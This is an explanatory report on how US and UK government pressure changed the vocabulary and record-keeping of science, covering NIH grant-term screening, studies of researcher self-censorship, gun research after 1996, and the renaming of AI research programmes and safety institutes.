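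On 16 June 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down NIH's directives and declared hundreds of the terminations void. In August the Supreme Court held that the judge probably lacked jurisdiction over the terminated grants, whose holders would have to sue for their money in another court. But it declined to stay the ruling against the directives, according to the *APHA v. NIH Stipulation Agreement* from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented some of the researchers. Also in August, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, ordered a new review of all grants and wrote that there was no list of "banned words".

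In December 2025 NIH introduced a "computational text analysis tool" that searches grants for terms possibly at odds with the administration's priorities. Staff must examine any grant it flags. In 2026 a program director told Government Executive (*‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’*) that employees had never received the list of terms and had pieced one together from grants that ran into trouble. When the tool flagged the phrase "diverse perspectives", the employee could either write a justification for "diverse" or have the researcher change the phrase to "various perspectives". In June 2026 *Nature* reported at least 235 flagged terms, including "gender", "equity", "queer" and "climate change".

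Seventeen researchers sued NIH on 16 September 2026. In the ACLU's *Complaint* (2026), they state that NIH requires the removal of every flagged term, which is stricter than the program director's account. According to Xie and colleagues, they also state that NIH built the tool from words that appeared often in the grants it terminated in 2025. If so, a word could enter the list even if it had nothing to do with why those grants were terminated.

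Arghavan Salles, a plaintiff in a class action against NIH, is a Stanford surgeon who has studied sexual harassment in medicine for over 15 years. She described her past work in a new application without using "gender", "equity" or "sexual". Another plaintiff, Andrea Rosso of the University of Pittsburgh, offered to remove "structural racism" and "racial disparities" from a study of dementia among African Americans. Knott (2026) reported in *Researchers Accuse NIH of Viewpoint Discrimination in New Class Action Lawsuit* that NIH still cancelled the grant of nearly $10 million in its final year.

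### The administration's case

NIH officials defended the screening as a matter of scientific quality. In the December guidance, which NOTUS obtained for *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include 'Health Equity,' 'Structural Racism'*, they objected that "health equity" and "structural racism" were poorly defined, and asked for concepts with "objective and measurable variables". A project on health equity could become a project on a particular health disparity. Studies could still focus on a racial group if there was a scientific reason, such as a disease more common in that group. The officials told staff to renegotiate the substance of projects and warned them that they were "not just 'changing words.'"

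Some of this is ordinary scientific criticism. A reviewer of any politics might ask an applicant how to measure structural racism. The guidance also openly limited subjects, accepting research on health disparities only where healthcare or biomedical science directly influences the matter under study. It gave poverty, employment and immigration as examples that don't qualify. The government has wide latitude to choose topics, and the plaintiffs concede that it may set funding priorities. But scientific quality is a weak reason to replace "diverse perspectives" with "various perspectives", which is no easier to measure.

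The administration's supporters also argue that the earlier vocabulary was itself political and that officials had pressed scientists to use it. The Senate staff traced this vocabulary to a White House task force that told agencies in 2022 to bring diversity considerations into "all aspects of science planning, execution, and communication". In his August 2025 order on grantmaking, quoted in Ginexi's *The Executive Orders Blocking Your NIH Grant*, the president complained that over a quarter of new NSF grants went to diversity and "other far-left initiatives". He was presumably using the Senate staff's figure of 27 per cent for grants starting in early 2024.

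There is good evidence that some applicants wrote about diversity because funders wanted it. NIH had changed its review of the programmes that train physician-scientists so that funding depended partly on diversity. *Perspectives on National Institutes of Health Funding Requirements*, a study of these programmes' leaders, concluded that the change "compelled" them to adopt diversity efforts, which they also had to document in detail. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, told the environmental news site Grist about an NSF application from late 2024 on climate and Midwestern farming, which included a line about talking to a diverse group of farmers. By the time NSF reviewed it, Ford said, language "that was required four months ago was now actually a death sentence". NSF asked the team to promise to talk to "all American farmers" instead, and funded the project in April 2025.

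Xie and colleagues searched older awards for the 235 terms and found at least one in 6.4 per cent of new NIH awards in 2015 and 15.8 per cent in 2024. The rise was slightly larger when they compared the same lead investigators over time (9.7 percentage points against 9.4), so it did not come mainly from new kinds of researcher winning grants. Over roughly the same period, the share at NSF rose from 29.2 to 38.4 per cent. Xie's team concludes that word stems such as "equit-" and "underrepresent-" reflect when a proposal was written more than what kind of research it describes.

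These figures support the complaint about vocabulary better than the complaint about research. They also suggest a less dramatic change than the Senate staff reported, with diversity grants rising from 0.29 per cent of NSF's new awards in 2021 to 27 per cent three years later. The two sets of figures use different lists and methods, but the ninetyfold rise the staff found by searching for words may reflect changes in how people filled in forms.

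NSF's forms had asked for such statements long before 2021. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) replied to the Senate report that most of the flagged grants were there because of their "broader impacts" sections, in which the law requires every applicant to describe benefits to society. The benefits the law recognises include increasing the participation of women and passing technology to industry. Many applicants chose diversity because it was relevant, easy to write about or likely to please reviewers. Applicants did face pressure before 2025, but it mostly rewarded the use of certain words. After January 2025, researchers could lose grants already in progress for using the same words.

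### Measuring the missing words

Neil Mehta and Anupam Jena published the first large count in *The BMJ* in December 2025. In the summaries of 17,701 grants that NIH newly awarded in 2024 and 2025, they counted words from lists compiled by the *New York Times* and the writers' organisation PEN America, including "abortion", "disability", "racism" and "women". BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, reports that use of the listed words fell by 25 per cent between January 2024 and June 2025.

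The rate fell most steeply between October and November 2024, from 11.11 listed words per 1,000 to 5.42, which was too early for any order to have caused it. The presidential election on 5 November is the obvious explanation, since applicants or NIH staff might have foreseen trouble and cut the words in advance, which would be self-censorship in the strict sense. However, researchers usually write an application many months before NIH makes the award, so somebody would have had to revise the summaries shortly before they came out.

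Some of the deletions may have been made in 2025. Xie and colleagues looked at continuing awards that NIH had issued before 20 January 2025 and whose earlier summaries contained a screened term. In the public files, 22.8 per cent of these have altered summaries, compared with 0.8 per cent of awards without such terms. NIH does not publish the date of an edit, so files downloaded in summer 2025 could show deletions made that spring under dates from the previous autumn.

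Late editing is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If new awards resembled continuing ones, and every altered summary had lost all its listed words, the rate would have fallen by about a quarter, not by half. Late editing also doesn't explain why awards from October, which were just as open to it, still contained so many of the words. October may have been unusual. With an overall fall of only 25 per cent, either its rate was well above January's or some of the words later returned. Anticipation of the new government probably played a part in November, but the timing alone can't show how much.

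Mehta and Jena's other comparison is more reliable because it follows the same projects. In 1,967 pairs of summaries from 2024 and 2025, listed words disappeared at ten times the rate of ordinary control words. They say this is consistent with researchers changing their language to avoid government review. But NIH was asking for the deletions for much of that period, so the count includes both self-censorship and compliance with NIH requests.

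Grist's reporters counted NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or abstract. Their article, republished by Government Executive as *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals*, reports a 77 per cent drop, from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. Those counts give a drop of 83 per cent, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but the drop is very large either way.

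Grist attributes the drop in grants mentioning "climate change" partly to NSF approving fewer climate projects and partly to researchers leaving the phrase out. "Extreme weather" became more common as "climate change" became rarer, as would be expected if researchers were relabelling their work. Ford has seen grants that clearly study the effects of climate change "get through with no problem" as long as they do not use the term. But word counts cannot show how much of the 741-grant drop came from projects that changed their description and how much from projects that were never funded. Separating the two would require following individual grants.

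Researchers may also keep using substitute terms after the pressure ends. Austin Becker, who studies how ports can withstand storms and floods, began to write "coastal resilience" instead of "climate" during Trump's first term, and told Grist that his group had "kind of just stuck with that ever since".

### Research that dropped out of the count

Xie, Zhang and Wang followed individual grants through NIH's own accounting. Since 2008 NIH has used software to sort its awards into spending categories, now more than 300, based on each award's title, abstract, statement of relevance to public health and specific aims. It reports the totals to Congress and the public every year. One category, Racial and Ethnic Minority Health Research, covers work on the distinctive health characteristics of minority groups, but not projects that merely break down their results by race. In 2025, therefore, NIH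 was asking for changes to the same text it used to count its spending.

The three researchers compared the 2024 and 2025 summaries of 37,790 awards that continued from one year to the next. Among the 5,461 whose 2024 summary contained a screened term, 39.7 per cent had lost every such term by 2025. In the previous year, 4 out of 5,242 had. Summaries lost all their screened terms in 27.8 per cent of the continuations that NIH issued on time and 54.6 per cent of those it issued more than 90 days late. Most of these flagged awards came out after the June ruling against the directives, so the ruling evidently did not stop the editing. Phrases such as "a minority of cells" almost always survived, so whoever made the changes was considering what the words meant in context.

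The edits also removed the names of the people under study. Xie's team had reviewers check sentences that named groups such as Black, Hispanic or low-income people. In an estimated 47.6 per cent of these, the edits kept the sentence but removed the name. For comparison groups such as veterans, twins and caregivers, the figure was 0.2 per cent. The names had been informative about who took part in the research. Among the small share of new awards whose clinical trials had published enrolment figures, the Black share of participants was 60 percentage points higher in awards whose titles named Black people than in awards that did not name them.

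Projects whose summaries stopped naming racial or ethnic populations usually lost the minority-health spending category. Among continuing projects in that category, 773 of the 778 with unchanged summaries (99.4 per cent) kept it in 2025, compared with 44 of the 281 whose summaries no longer named any such population (15.7 per cent). All of these projects still had their funding. Some of the 281 still appeared in related categories such as health disparities, but 110 of them, with $59.5 million in 2025, appeared in none of the five categories that Xie's team considered closest.

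Most of the projects that lost the category had probably belonged in it. Two reviewers read the earlier summaries and published records of 50 such projects, chosen at random, without knowing that they had lost the category. They concluded that 42 had met the official definition in 2024, which suggests that the software was not just correcting old mistakes about projects that had only mentioned minorities in passing. The software had not malfunctioned either. When reviewers read the new summaries of 70 projects that had lost the category, they found that 63 no longer met the definition. The software had classified those summaries correctly, but they no longer described the projects as they had stood a year earlier.

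Xie, Zhang and Wang call the result "uncounted science", meaning research that the government still pays for but its records no longer show. NIH's published total for minority health research fell from $2,612 million in 2024 to $1,944 million in 2025. A member of Congress comparing the two figures would naturally conclude that NIH had cut such research by a quarter. In the awards that Xie's team could trace, about a fifth of the net fall came from continuing projects whose summaries had stopped naming a minority. Much of the decline was real, because most of the rest came from awards that had dropped out of the files by 2025 and that new ones did not fully replace.

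The comparison has weaknesses. The awards whose summaries NIH left alone are not a true control group, because NIH may have looked less closely at them. The reviewers were two of the paper's three authors and a colleague, and all knew what the study was about. The specific aims, which the software also reads, are not public, and officials could have changed those too.

It is much less clear whether the research itself changed. Reviewers compared 70 pairs of summaries, and in 49 the new version also recast an aim, treatment or outcome that had concerned the minority group. A scientist may have rewritten the aims to satisfy an official and carried on as before, or may have done what the new text described.

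Xie's team checked records outside NIH's control for clinical trials that were under way in January 2025 and linked to these grants. By September 2026, 4.5 per cent of trials had stopped early where the grant summary had dropped the group's name, against 2.5 per cent where the summary was unchanged, a difference that could be due to chance. Where the summary had dropped the name, 7 of 45 trials had stopped naming the group in their eligibility rules, compared with 5 of 105 where it was unchanged. This is a hint that some research changed, but the numbers are small and 20 months is a short time in medicine.

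Rewording often made no difference for grants that named sexual and gender minorities. NIH terminated 46.7 per cent of these 2024 awards at some point, against 4.8 per cent of all awards, although it may since have reinstated most of those it terminated. After adjusting for the number of listed words in each award, the institute and the type of grant, the termination rate was 37.8 percentage points higher than for other awards. The excess was 3.2 points for awards that named Hispanic people and close to zero for those that named Black people. Xie and colleagues infer that officials were objecting to the subject of the awards on sexual and gender minorities, a problem that rewording could not fix.

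Most project summaries that lost a population's name have not regained it. Among 200 such projects that had a new entry by the end of September 2026, 3 named the population again. The court had struck down the March 2025 guidance fifteen months before that.

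## Do researchers under such pressure change their questions or only their wording?

NIH's edited summaries could not show whether the research itself had changed, and a researcher who decides not to propose a study leaves no summary. Better evidence comes from asking researchers what they did and from papers that don't need an agency's approval.

### Researchers who kept their grants

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. In October several members of Congress asked NIH's director to justify ten grants, and a committee staffer then mistakenly sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. NIH reviewed every grant on it and cancelled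 none.

The politicians had attacked these researchers in public without taking any money from them, so any changes the researchers made were a response to what might happen next. For *The Chilling Effect*, the sociologist Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006, then sent a survey to all 162 people whose grants had been attacked and received 82 responses.

Of these researchers, 51 per cent said they had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS", "sex workers" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later NIH applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", one wrote. Most regarded such changes as cosmetic, and NIH project officers often recommended them. A few researchers said that some of the officers' recommendations amounted to asking for a different project.

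About a quarter of the researchers in Kempner's study changed more than their wording. Seven per cent reframed their studies, including a sexuality researcher who stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to sexual health in married heterosexual couples. Another 17 per cent dropped a study or chose not to renew one. In the abstract, Kempner combines these two groups and reports that a quarter eliminated entire topics. Four people changed careers, including one who moved abroad and one who left academic research. Ten per cent said they felt proud to be on the list, but Kempner found that researchers who saw it as an honour also censored themselves.

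Three times as many researchers removed words as dropped studies. The 17 per cent who dropped studies were about 14 people, and if nobody who ignored the survey had dropped one, the share would fall to 9 per cent of the 162. The survey could also have understated the share, since three people declined to take part because they feared a subpoena for the data. The researchers were recalling decisions two or three years old. Kempner also had no comparison group of similar researchers whom the list had missed, so she could not tell how many of the abandoned studies would have ended anyway. She noted that nobody could check the answers by searching NIH's database, because the researchers had removed the searchable words.

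### Papers that no agency edits

Working papers in economics offer a way round this problem. Economists circulate these complete drafts before a journal reviews them, so the date on a paper is close to the date of writing. No government office approves the text. *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) searched the abstracts of 28,081 working papers posted between January 2020 and June 2026 for 197 terms that the *New York Times* had reported as flagged by US agencies in early 2025.

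Many of these terms have unrelated meanings in economics. "Equity" can mean shares in a company, "bias" a statistical error and "race" a contest between firms. The three economists therefore used a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, to classify each flagged word in the context of its abstract as concerning gender, race, the environment, economic inequality or something else. They checked the labels against the subject codes economists choose for their own papers. Of the papers labelled as concerning gender, 35 per cent carried the code for the economics of gender, compared with 0.3 per cent of the others.

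They then needed economists who had less to fear, so they ranked US universities by the share of their research spending that comes from the federal government and split them at the median. They assigned a paper to the group more reliant on federal money if at least half of its authors worked at universities in that group. This gave 7,621 papers in the more reliant group and 7,401 in the other.

Interest in a subject rises and falls for many reasons, so comparing papers from before and after January 2025 would not be enough. Rohner and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a group that the event should have affected less. The percentages in this example, which are invented but close to the real ones, are the share of papers that use a flagged word about gender, race or the environment.

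| Universities | 2020–2024 | 2025–2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reliant on federal money | 12.5 | 11.0 | −1.5 |
| Less reliant on federal money | 12.5 | 13.5 | +1.0 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −2.5 |

Use of the words fell by 1.5 points, to 11.0 per cent, at the more reliant universities, but rose at the less reliant ones. The method assumes that the more reliant universities would otherwise have followed the same path and reached 13.5 per cent, so the estimated effect is a fall of 2.5 points. This assumption is reasonable if the two groups moved together beforehand, and between 2020 and 2024 they roughly did.

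The real estimate was also a fall of 2.5 points, about a fifth of the usual share. If the pressure had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nineteen. A simpler comparison of all papers before 2025 with all papers since gives a fall of 2.7 points, which would occur by chance about one time in forty. The fall was larger in 2026 than in 2025. Papers from the less reliant universities did not change relative to British papers.

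Another test shuffled the "more reliant" label among US universities 100,000 times and repeated the calculation each time. About 4.5 per cent of the shuffles gave a result as large as the real one.

Losing a grant does not explain the fall. Fewer than one in five of the US papers acknowledged federal funding, and the fall remained when Rohner and colleagues excluded every paper that did. It also remained when they accounted for universities that had closed diversity offices or removed diversity language from their websites. They conclude that self-censorship is the likelier cause, though they allow that economists may have been responding to what they thought their administrators expected.

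### Fewer words or fewer questions?

To see whether economists had changed their subjects, Rohner and colleagues used the language model to classify whether gender, race or the environment was each paper's core question or a side issue. Papers with one of these topics as their core question accounted for 1.5 points of the 2.7-point fall, and papers that treated it as a side issue accounted for 1.2. Neither decline is large enough on its own to rule out chance.

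The split suggests that economists were doing more than deleting incidental uses of words like "women" from papers about something else. But it does not prove that they abandoned research on these subjects. A paper is counted only if its abstract contains a flagged word, so the count would fall equally whether an economist dropped a core question about pollution or kept it and deleted the word "pollution" from the abstract.

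The three economists dealt with this by giving the language model every abstract again, without mentioning the list, and asking which subjects each abstract discussed. The result was clearest for the environment. Only a quarter of papers on that subject had used a flagged word before 2025, so an economist could easily write about it without one. Use of flagged words fell by about one point at the more reliant universities compared with the less reliant ones, but writing about the environment did not decline. Economists at the more reliant universities seem to have kept their topic and changed their vocabulary.

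Relative to Britain, the share of American papers on the environment fell by more than two points, and by about as much at the less reliant universities as at the more reliant ones. This could mean that American economists in general turned away from the subject, or that British economists turned towards it. The estimates are also too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

For gender and race, the second reading could not distinguish a change in wording from a change in research. Before 2025, 85 per cent of the papers on these subjects used a flagged word, since it is hard to describe a study of women's wages without "women", "female" or "gender". An economist who wants to avoid the flagged words has to avoid the subject or describe it very vaguely. A real loss of research is therefore more plausible here than for the environment, but the estimated fall of 1.8 points could be due to chance.

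Two other checks weaken the main result. When Rohner and colleagues followed individual economists and classified them by their own university, the fall was only 1.2 points and not statistically significant. The fall returned to 2.7 points when they classified economists by where most of the team on each paper worked. But economists choose their co-authors, which makes the second result less reliable, even though Rohner and colleagues found no sign that people were switching teams after 2024.

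The other check counted any flagged word in an abstract, whatever it meant, and found no fall. The paper attributes this to technical uses of words like "equity" and "bias", which hide changes in the sensitive uses. That is reasonable, since finance papers would still need to mention equity. Still, the headline number depends on a language model's judgement of context. The best evidence that does not depend on it comes from the full texts. The share of papers with enough flagged words to rank in the top tenth for density by the standards of earlier years fell by 2.0 percentage points at the more reliant universities, though this estimate is only borderline significant.

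An economics paper often takes years, so economists must have started most of those from early 2025 before anyone had seen a list. They could quickly reword an abstract or delay posting a draft, but if they stopped starting new projects on these subjects, most of the resulting drop in papers would come later.

### Gun research after 1996

American research on gun violence has a much longer record. In 1996, after lobbying by the National Rifle Association, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". The ban is known as the Dickey Amendment, after the Arkansas congressman Jay Dickey. Congress also redirected $2.6 million of the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had spent on firearm injuries the year before, to brain injuries. It applied the same wording to NIH in a spending law passed in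 2011.

The amendment allowed research on gun violence but did not say where research ended and advocacy began. Officials who had just lost $2.6 million had good reason to be cautious, and the CDC largely stopped funding the subject. Two physicians, David Stark and Nigam Shah, measured the gap in a 2017 study in *JAMA*. They used the leading causes of death in the United States to estimate how much research money and how many publications a cause usually attracts for the number of people it kills. By that standard, gun violence would have been expected to receive about $1.4 billion of federal money between 2004 and 2015. It received $22 million, or 1.6 per cent. Researchers published 1,738 papers on it, about 4.5 per cent of the number expected from its death toll.

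The number of deaths from a cause is a crude guide to how much research it needs. Medical agencies have always spent more on diseases that a laboratory might cure than on injuries, and a search for gun studies would miss any that researchers had described as something else. But a shortfall of more than 95 per cent is too large for rewording to explain. Congress cut the money and added the warning at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the shortfall came from fear of the wording.

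Dickey came to regret the result, and in 2012 he called for gun research in an article written with Mark Rosenberg, who had run the CDC's injury centre when Congress passed the amendment. In 2018 Congress stated that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, but it neither repealed the amendment nor provided new money. The recovery began with the 2020 budget, which gave the CDC and NIH $25 million between them, more than Stark and Shah had counted over twelve years. Congress repeated the sum in the following years. The amendment's wording had not changed, which suggests that researchers had mainly lacked money and official reassurance. The recovery started from a small base, since a field with almost no grants trains few students.

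### Pressure from colleagues

Clark, Jussim and colleagues argued in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023) that in democracies much of the censorship of science comes from scientists themselves. They define censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality. "Hard" censorship uses power to stop an idea from spreading, as when a journal retracts a sound paper. "Soft" censorship relies on social penalties, such as a mentor's warning that a project will ruin a career. In their account, the motives are often kind, such as protecting the researcher from an outcry or protecting a vulnerable group from findings that others could use against it.

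In a national survey of American university teachers, 34 per cent said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25 per cent said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. These figures do not show how many people gave up a study, because a person can come under pressure and carry on. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* found that more conservative professors reported more self-censorship on all ten of the disputed conclusions it covered.

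An older experiment that Clark and colleagues describe comes closer to showing scientists blocking each other's research. The psychologist Stephen Ceci, one of their co-authors, and his collaborators sent university ethics boards research proposals that were identical except for their subject. The boards were more likely to reject a study of discrimination against white men than the same study of discrimination against women and minorities. They gave ordinary reasons, such as a small sample, but did not apply them consistently. A single rejected researcher could not have detected this, because each rejection looked like normal criticism. This also makes individual complaints of censorship hard to judge, and Clark and colleagues concede that some scientists who make them simply wrote weak papers.

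Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues had cited a survey of academics in New Zealand, and Ben Darlow and Ben Gray objected in a letter to the journal that its response rate was very low. In *Reply to Darlow and Gray* (2024), Clark and colleagues agreed that the survey's figures might be too high or too low. The two sides also disagreed about values. According to the reply, Darlow and Gray thought it sometimes necessary to suppress research to prevent harm, and wanted members of the communities concerned to take part in the research. Clark and colleagues answered that nobody has yet measured whether suppression prevents more harm than it causes.

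Anna Krylov, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, is a chemist at the University of Southern California who grew up in the Soviet Union. Her 2021 essay *The Peril of Politicizing Science* compared Soviet ideological control of science with current Western campaigns to retire words and to remove the names of morally compromised scientists from laws, buildings and prizes. She saw both as judging science by politics.

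The science writer Philip Ball replied in the same journal with *Science Is Political, and We Must Deal with It* (2021). He agreed that the Soviet state had done great damage, but denied that science could ever be free of politics. He noted that German professors who insisted on staying "apolitical" in the 1930s did not protest when the Nazis expelled their Jewish colleagues. He wanted people to judge each proposed renaming on its merits. He had helped persuade astronomers to rename lunar craters that honoured Johannes Stark and Philipp Lenard, who campaigned against "Jewish physics", but he saw no compelling reason to rename the Debye constant. He also pointed out that although University College London had taken the names of the eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson off its buildings, nobody proposed to take them out of textbooks.

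Krylov's defenders said Ball had responded to points she had not made. Andreas Bikfalvi of Bordeaux complained in Chemistry World's *Letters* (2021) that Ball had argued for diversity in science, a subject Krylov had not discussed. Ball replied that Bikfalvi misrepresented the issues.

Ball is right about the names. A physicist can study how electric fields split spectral lines without calling it the Stark effect, and German physicists could still calculate with relativity after they stopped mentioning Einstein. Krylov's comparison fits better where colleagues discourage a line of research. Even in the Soviet Union, though, genetics survived denunciation by colleagues until the state ordered its laboratories closed. Western academics who object to a topic can reject a paper or damage a career, but they have no ministry that can close a whole field's laboratories.

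In 2025 the US government began issuing orders about grants and their wording, which Krylov also criticised. *Whiplash* (Krylov, Tanzman and colleagues, 2026) considers it legitimate to remove ideological criteria that earlier administrations had built into research funding, but warns that sudden and indiscriminate reversals may also politicise science. The article offers questions for recognising when politics has gone too far. According to its press release, HxSTEM's *New Article Warns of “Whiplash” in U.S. Science Policy* (2026), one of them is whether anyone is regulating scientific language itself.

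## How have governments changed the vocabulary of AI research itself?

In the 1980s the British government funded artificial intelligence research under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS), ten years after an official report had discredited the term "artificial intelligence". Since 2025 the British and American governments have renamed their AI safety institutes, and the American government has tried to rename the whole field.

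### Lighthill, Alvey and a safer name

The Science Research Council, which funded much of the science done in British universities, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence research. His survey, published early in 1973 and reproduced as *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the work into three categories. Category A was automation, category B was work chiefly on robots, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain. B was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill thought that A and C each had a clear purpose and had made fair progress, but he harshly criticized B. If engineers and brain scientists took over the sound parts, the phrase "artificial intelligence" would have little left to describe.

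According to a historical note on the page *Lighthill 1973 Report*, the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders, and the loss lasted almost a decade. There seems to have been no rule against using the term "AI". Lighthill was a scientist making a scientific argument, and the damage came through the research budget.

The new name came from the research council. Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, records in *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (1984) that one of the council's subcommittees proposed a long-term IKBS programme in May 1982. That September a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom proposed a larger version, which the government adopted. Some AI researchers later suspected that officials and their advisers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" so they could fund the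 work without reopening the argument over Lighthill.

The programme's funding changed British AI research much more than its vocabulary did. According to a summary in *Contemporary Cybernetics* of Erik Arnold's official evaluation, Britain had very few AI scientists before the programme, and probably only one university department able to do the research. The summary describes the programme as a big success in reviving "Artificial Intelligence", the name that the officials had left out. British researchers had evidently kept the concept. Like the Soviet linguists who joined the cybernetics council, they gained from relabelling. The new label may have suited some of them better than others, since "knowledge-based system" plainly describes a program that stores a doctor's rules for diagnosis but not a walking robot.

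### From safety to security in Britain

Britain set up the first state-backed AI safety institute in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to study every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025). Kyle also promised that the work "won't change".

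His department contradicted him by announcing that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, objected to the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that military and intelligence agencies would be taking on systems with security weaknesses.

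The critics had a point about the word "security", which suggests an attacker. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* explains that "safety" also covers chatbots that spread misinformation and the wider effects of AI on society. A program that wrongly refuses people welfare benefits harms them without anybody intending it, and a security institute has less reason to look for such cases.

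Kyle's promise was easier to keep on crime and security, which were already part of the institute's remit. The government added a team to study criminal misuse of AI. The old remit had also covered the risk of AI becoming autonomous and the effectiveness of safety measures, and the department did not list either among the subjects it was dropping.

The new name may not have changed the research on these subjects, but the government openly removed bias from the institute's remit. Hogarth's remark suggests that bias research was never a large part of the institute's work, so its removal may have ended little research.

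### The American institute's three names

In March 2025, Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, had sent a new version of its research agreement to the companies and universities working with its United States AI Safety Institute (EMEA Tribune reprints the article as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*). The new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of partners and asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias".

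The new agreement changed the research as well as the terms, at least on paper. NIST dropped the development of tools for tracing where content came from and for labelling content made by AI. Partners could still build such tools at their own expense, but not as part of their joint work with the government. "Fairness" and "ideological bias" both concern ways a system can be unfair, and the choice between them also affects which faults researchers test for first.

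In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that he wanted the centre to study "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as well as foreign influence exerted through adversaries' AI systems. The centre stayed inside NIST and became industry's main point of contact with the government for testing commercial AI.

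Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion article for Harvard's Kennedy School, wrote that "when it comes to governing AI, language is never neutral" and saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

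Events since then give each of them some support. In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of the institute's partner consortium, which became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said that much of the earlier work would continue alongside wider aims, including investment and the adoption of AI. It restarted a group on chemical and biological security and required existing members to sign an amended agreement. ANSI (2026), the American standards body, lists a consortium task group with "Bias Effects" in its title, although the March 2025 agreement might have suggested that the word "bias" would disappear too. In July NIST opened a platform for grading AI models. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes it as a measure of performance in selected areas.

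The centre looks weaker. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. There were fears of heavy cuts as early as February 2025, although Fortune noted then that Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing.

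Carvao is probably right that priorities changed, but the removal of "safety" from the agency's name is the weakest evidence for it. An agency still called the AI Safety Institute could also lose its director and its right to publish.

A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would create by law a centre within NIST with yet another name, the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". By November the existing centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

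### A framework waiting for its deletions

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. According to the framework, NIST developed the first version, published in 2023, over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from business, universities, civil society and government.

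The plan presented the request as a matter of free speech, on the grounds that a government that lists misinformation as a risk encourages companies to suppress lawful opinions. The administration applied similar reasoning to its rules on what AI models sold to federal agencies may say. One objection to the request is that the White House was overruling a text that hundreds of organisations had negotiated. Another is that removing the words would also remove advice, because the first version advises organisations to make diversity a priority in the teams that manage AI risks.

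Thirteen months later, in August 2026, NIST's website still showed extracts from the 2023 text, under a notice that a revised version was in progress. A company following the framework therefore had the same list of risks as before. The instruction may still have had some effect, because companies had little reason to start work on subjects they knew were due to be removed. Nobody seems to have measured whether this kind of self-censorship happened.

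A finished revision of NIST's framework would probably affect research only indirectly. NIST does not pay anyone to follow the framework, but companies use such guides as checklists. Engineers who already worry about misinformation would keep testing for it, but new staff who learn the job from a checklist that omits it might not think to.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that the new term takes AI's existing legal definition.

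Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The order also says that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence, and credits them with expanding what people can do in science and medicine. Soviet critics in the 1950s attacked American talk of thinking machines as a boast, whereas the White House considers the name "artificial intelligence" too modest. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the name in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, and researchers have complained about it ever since.

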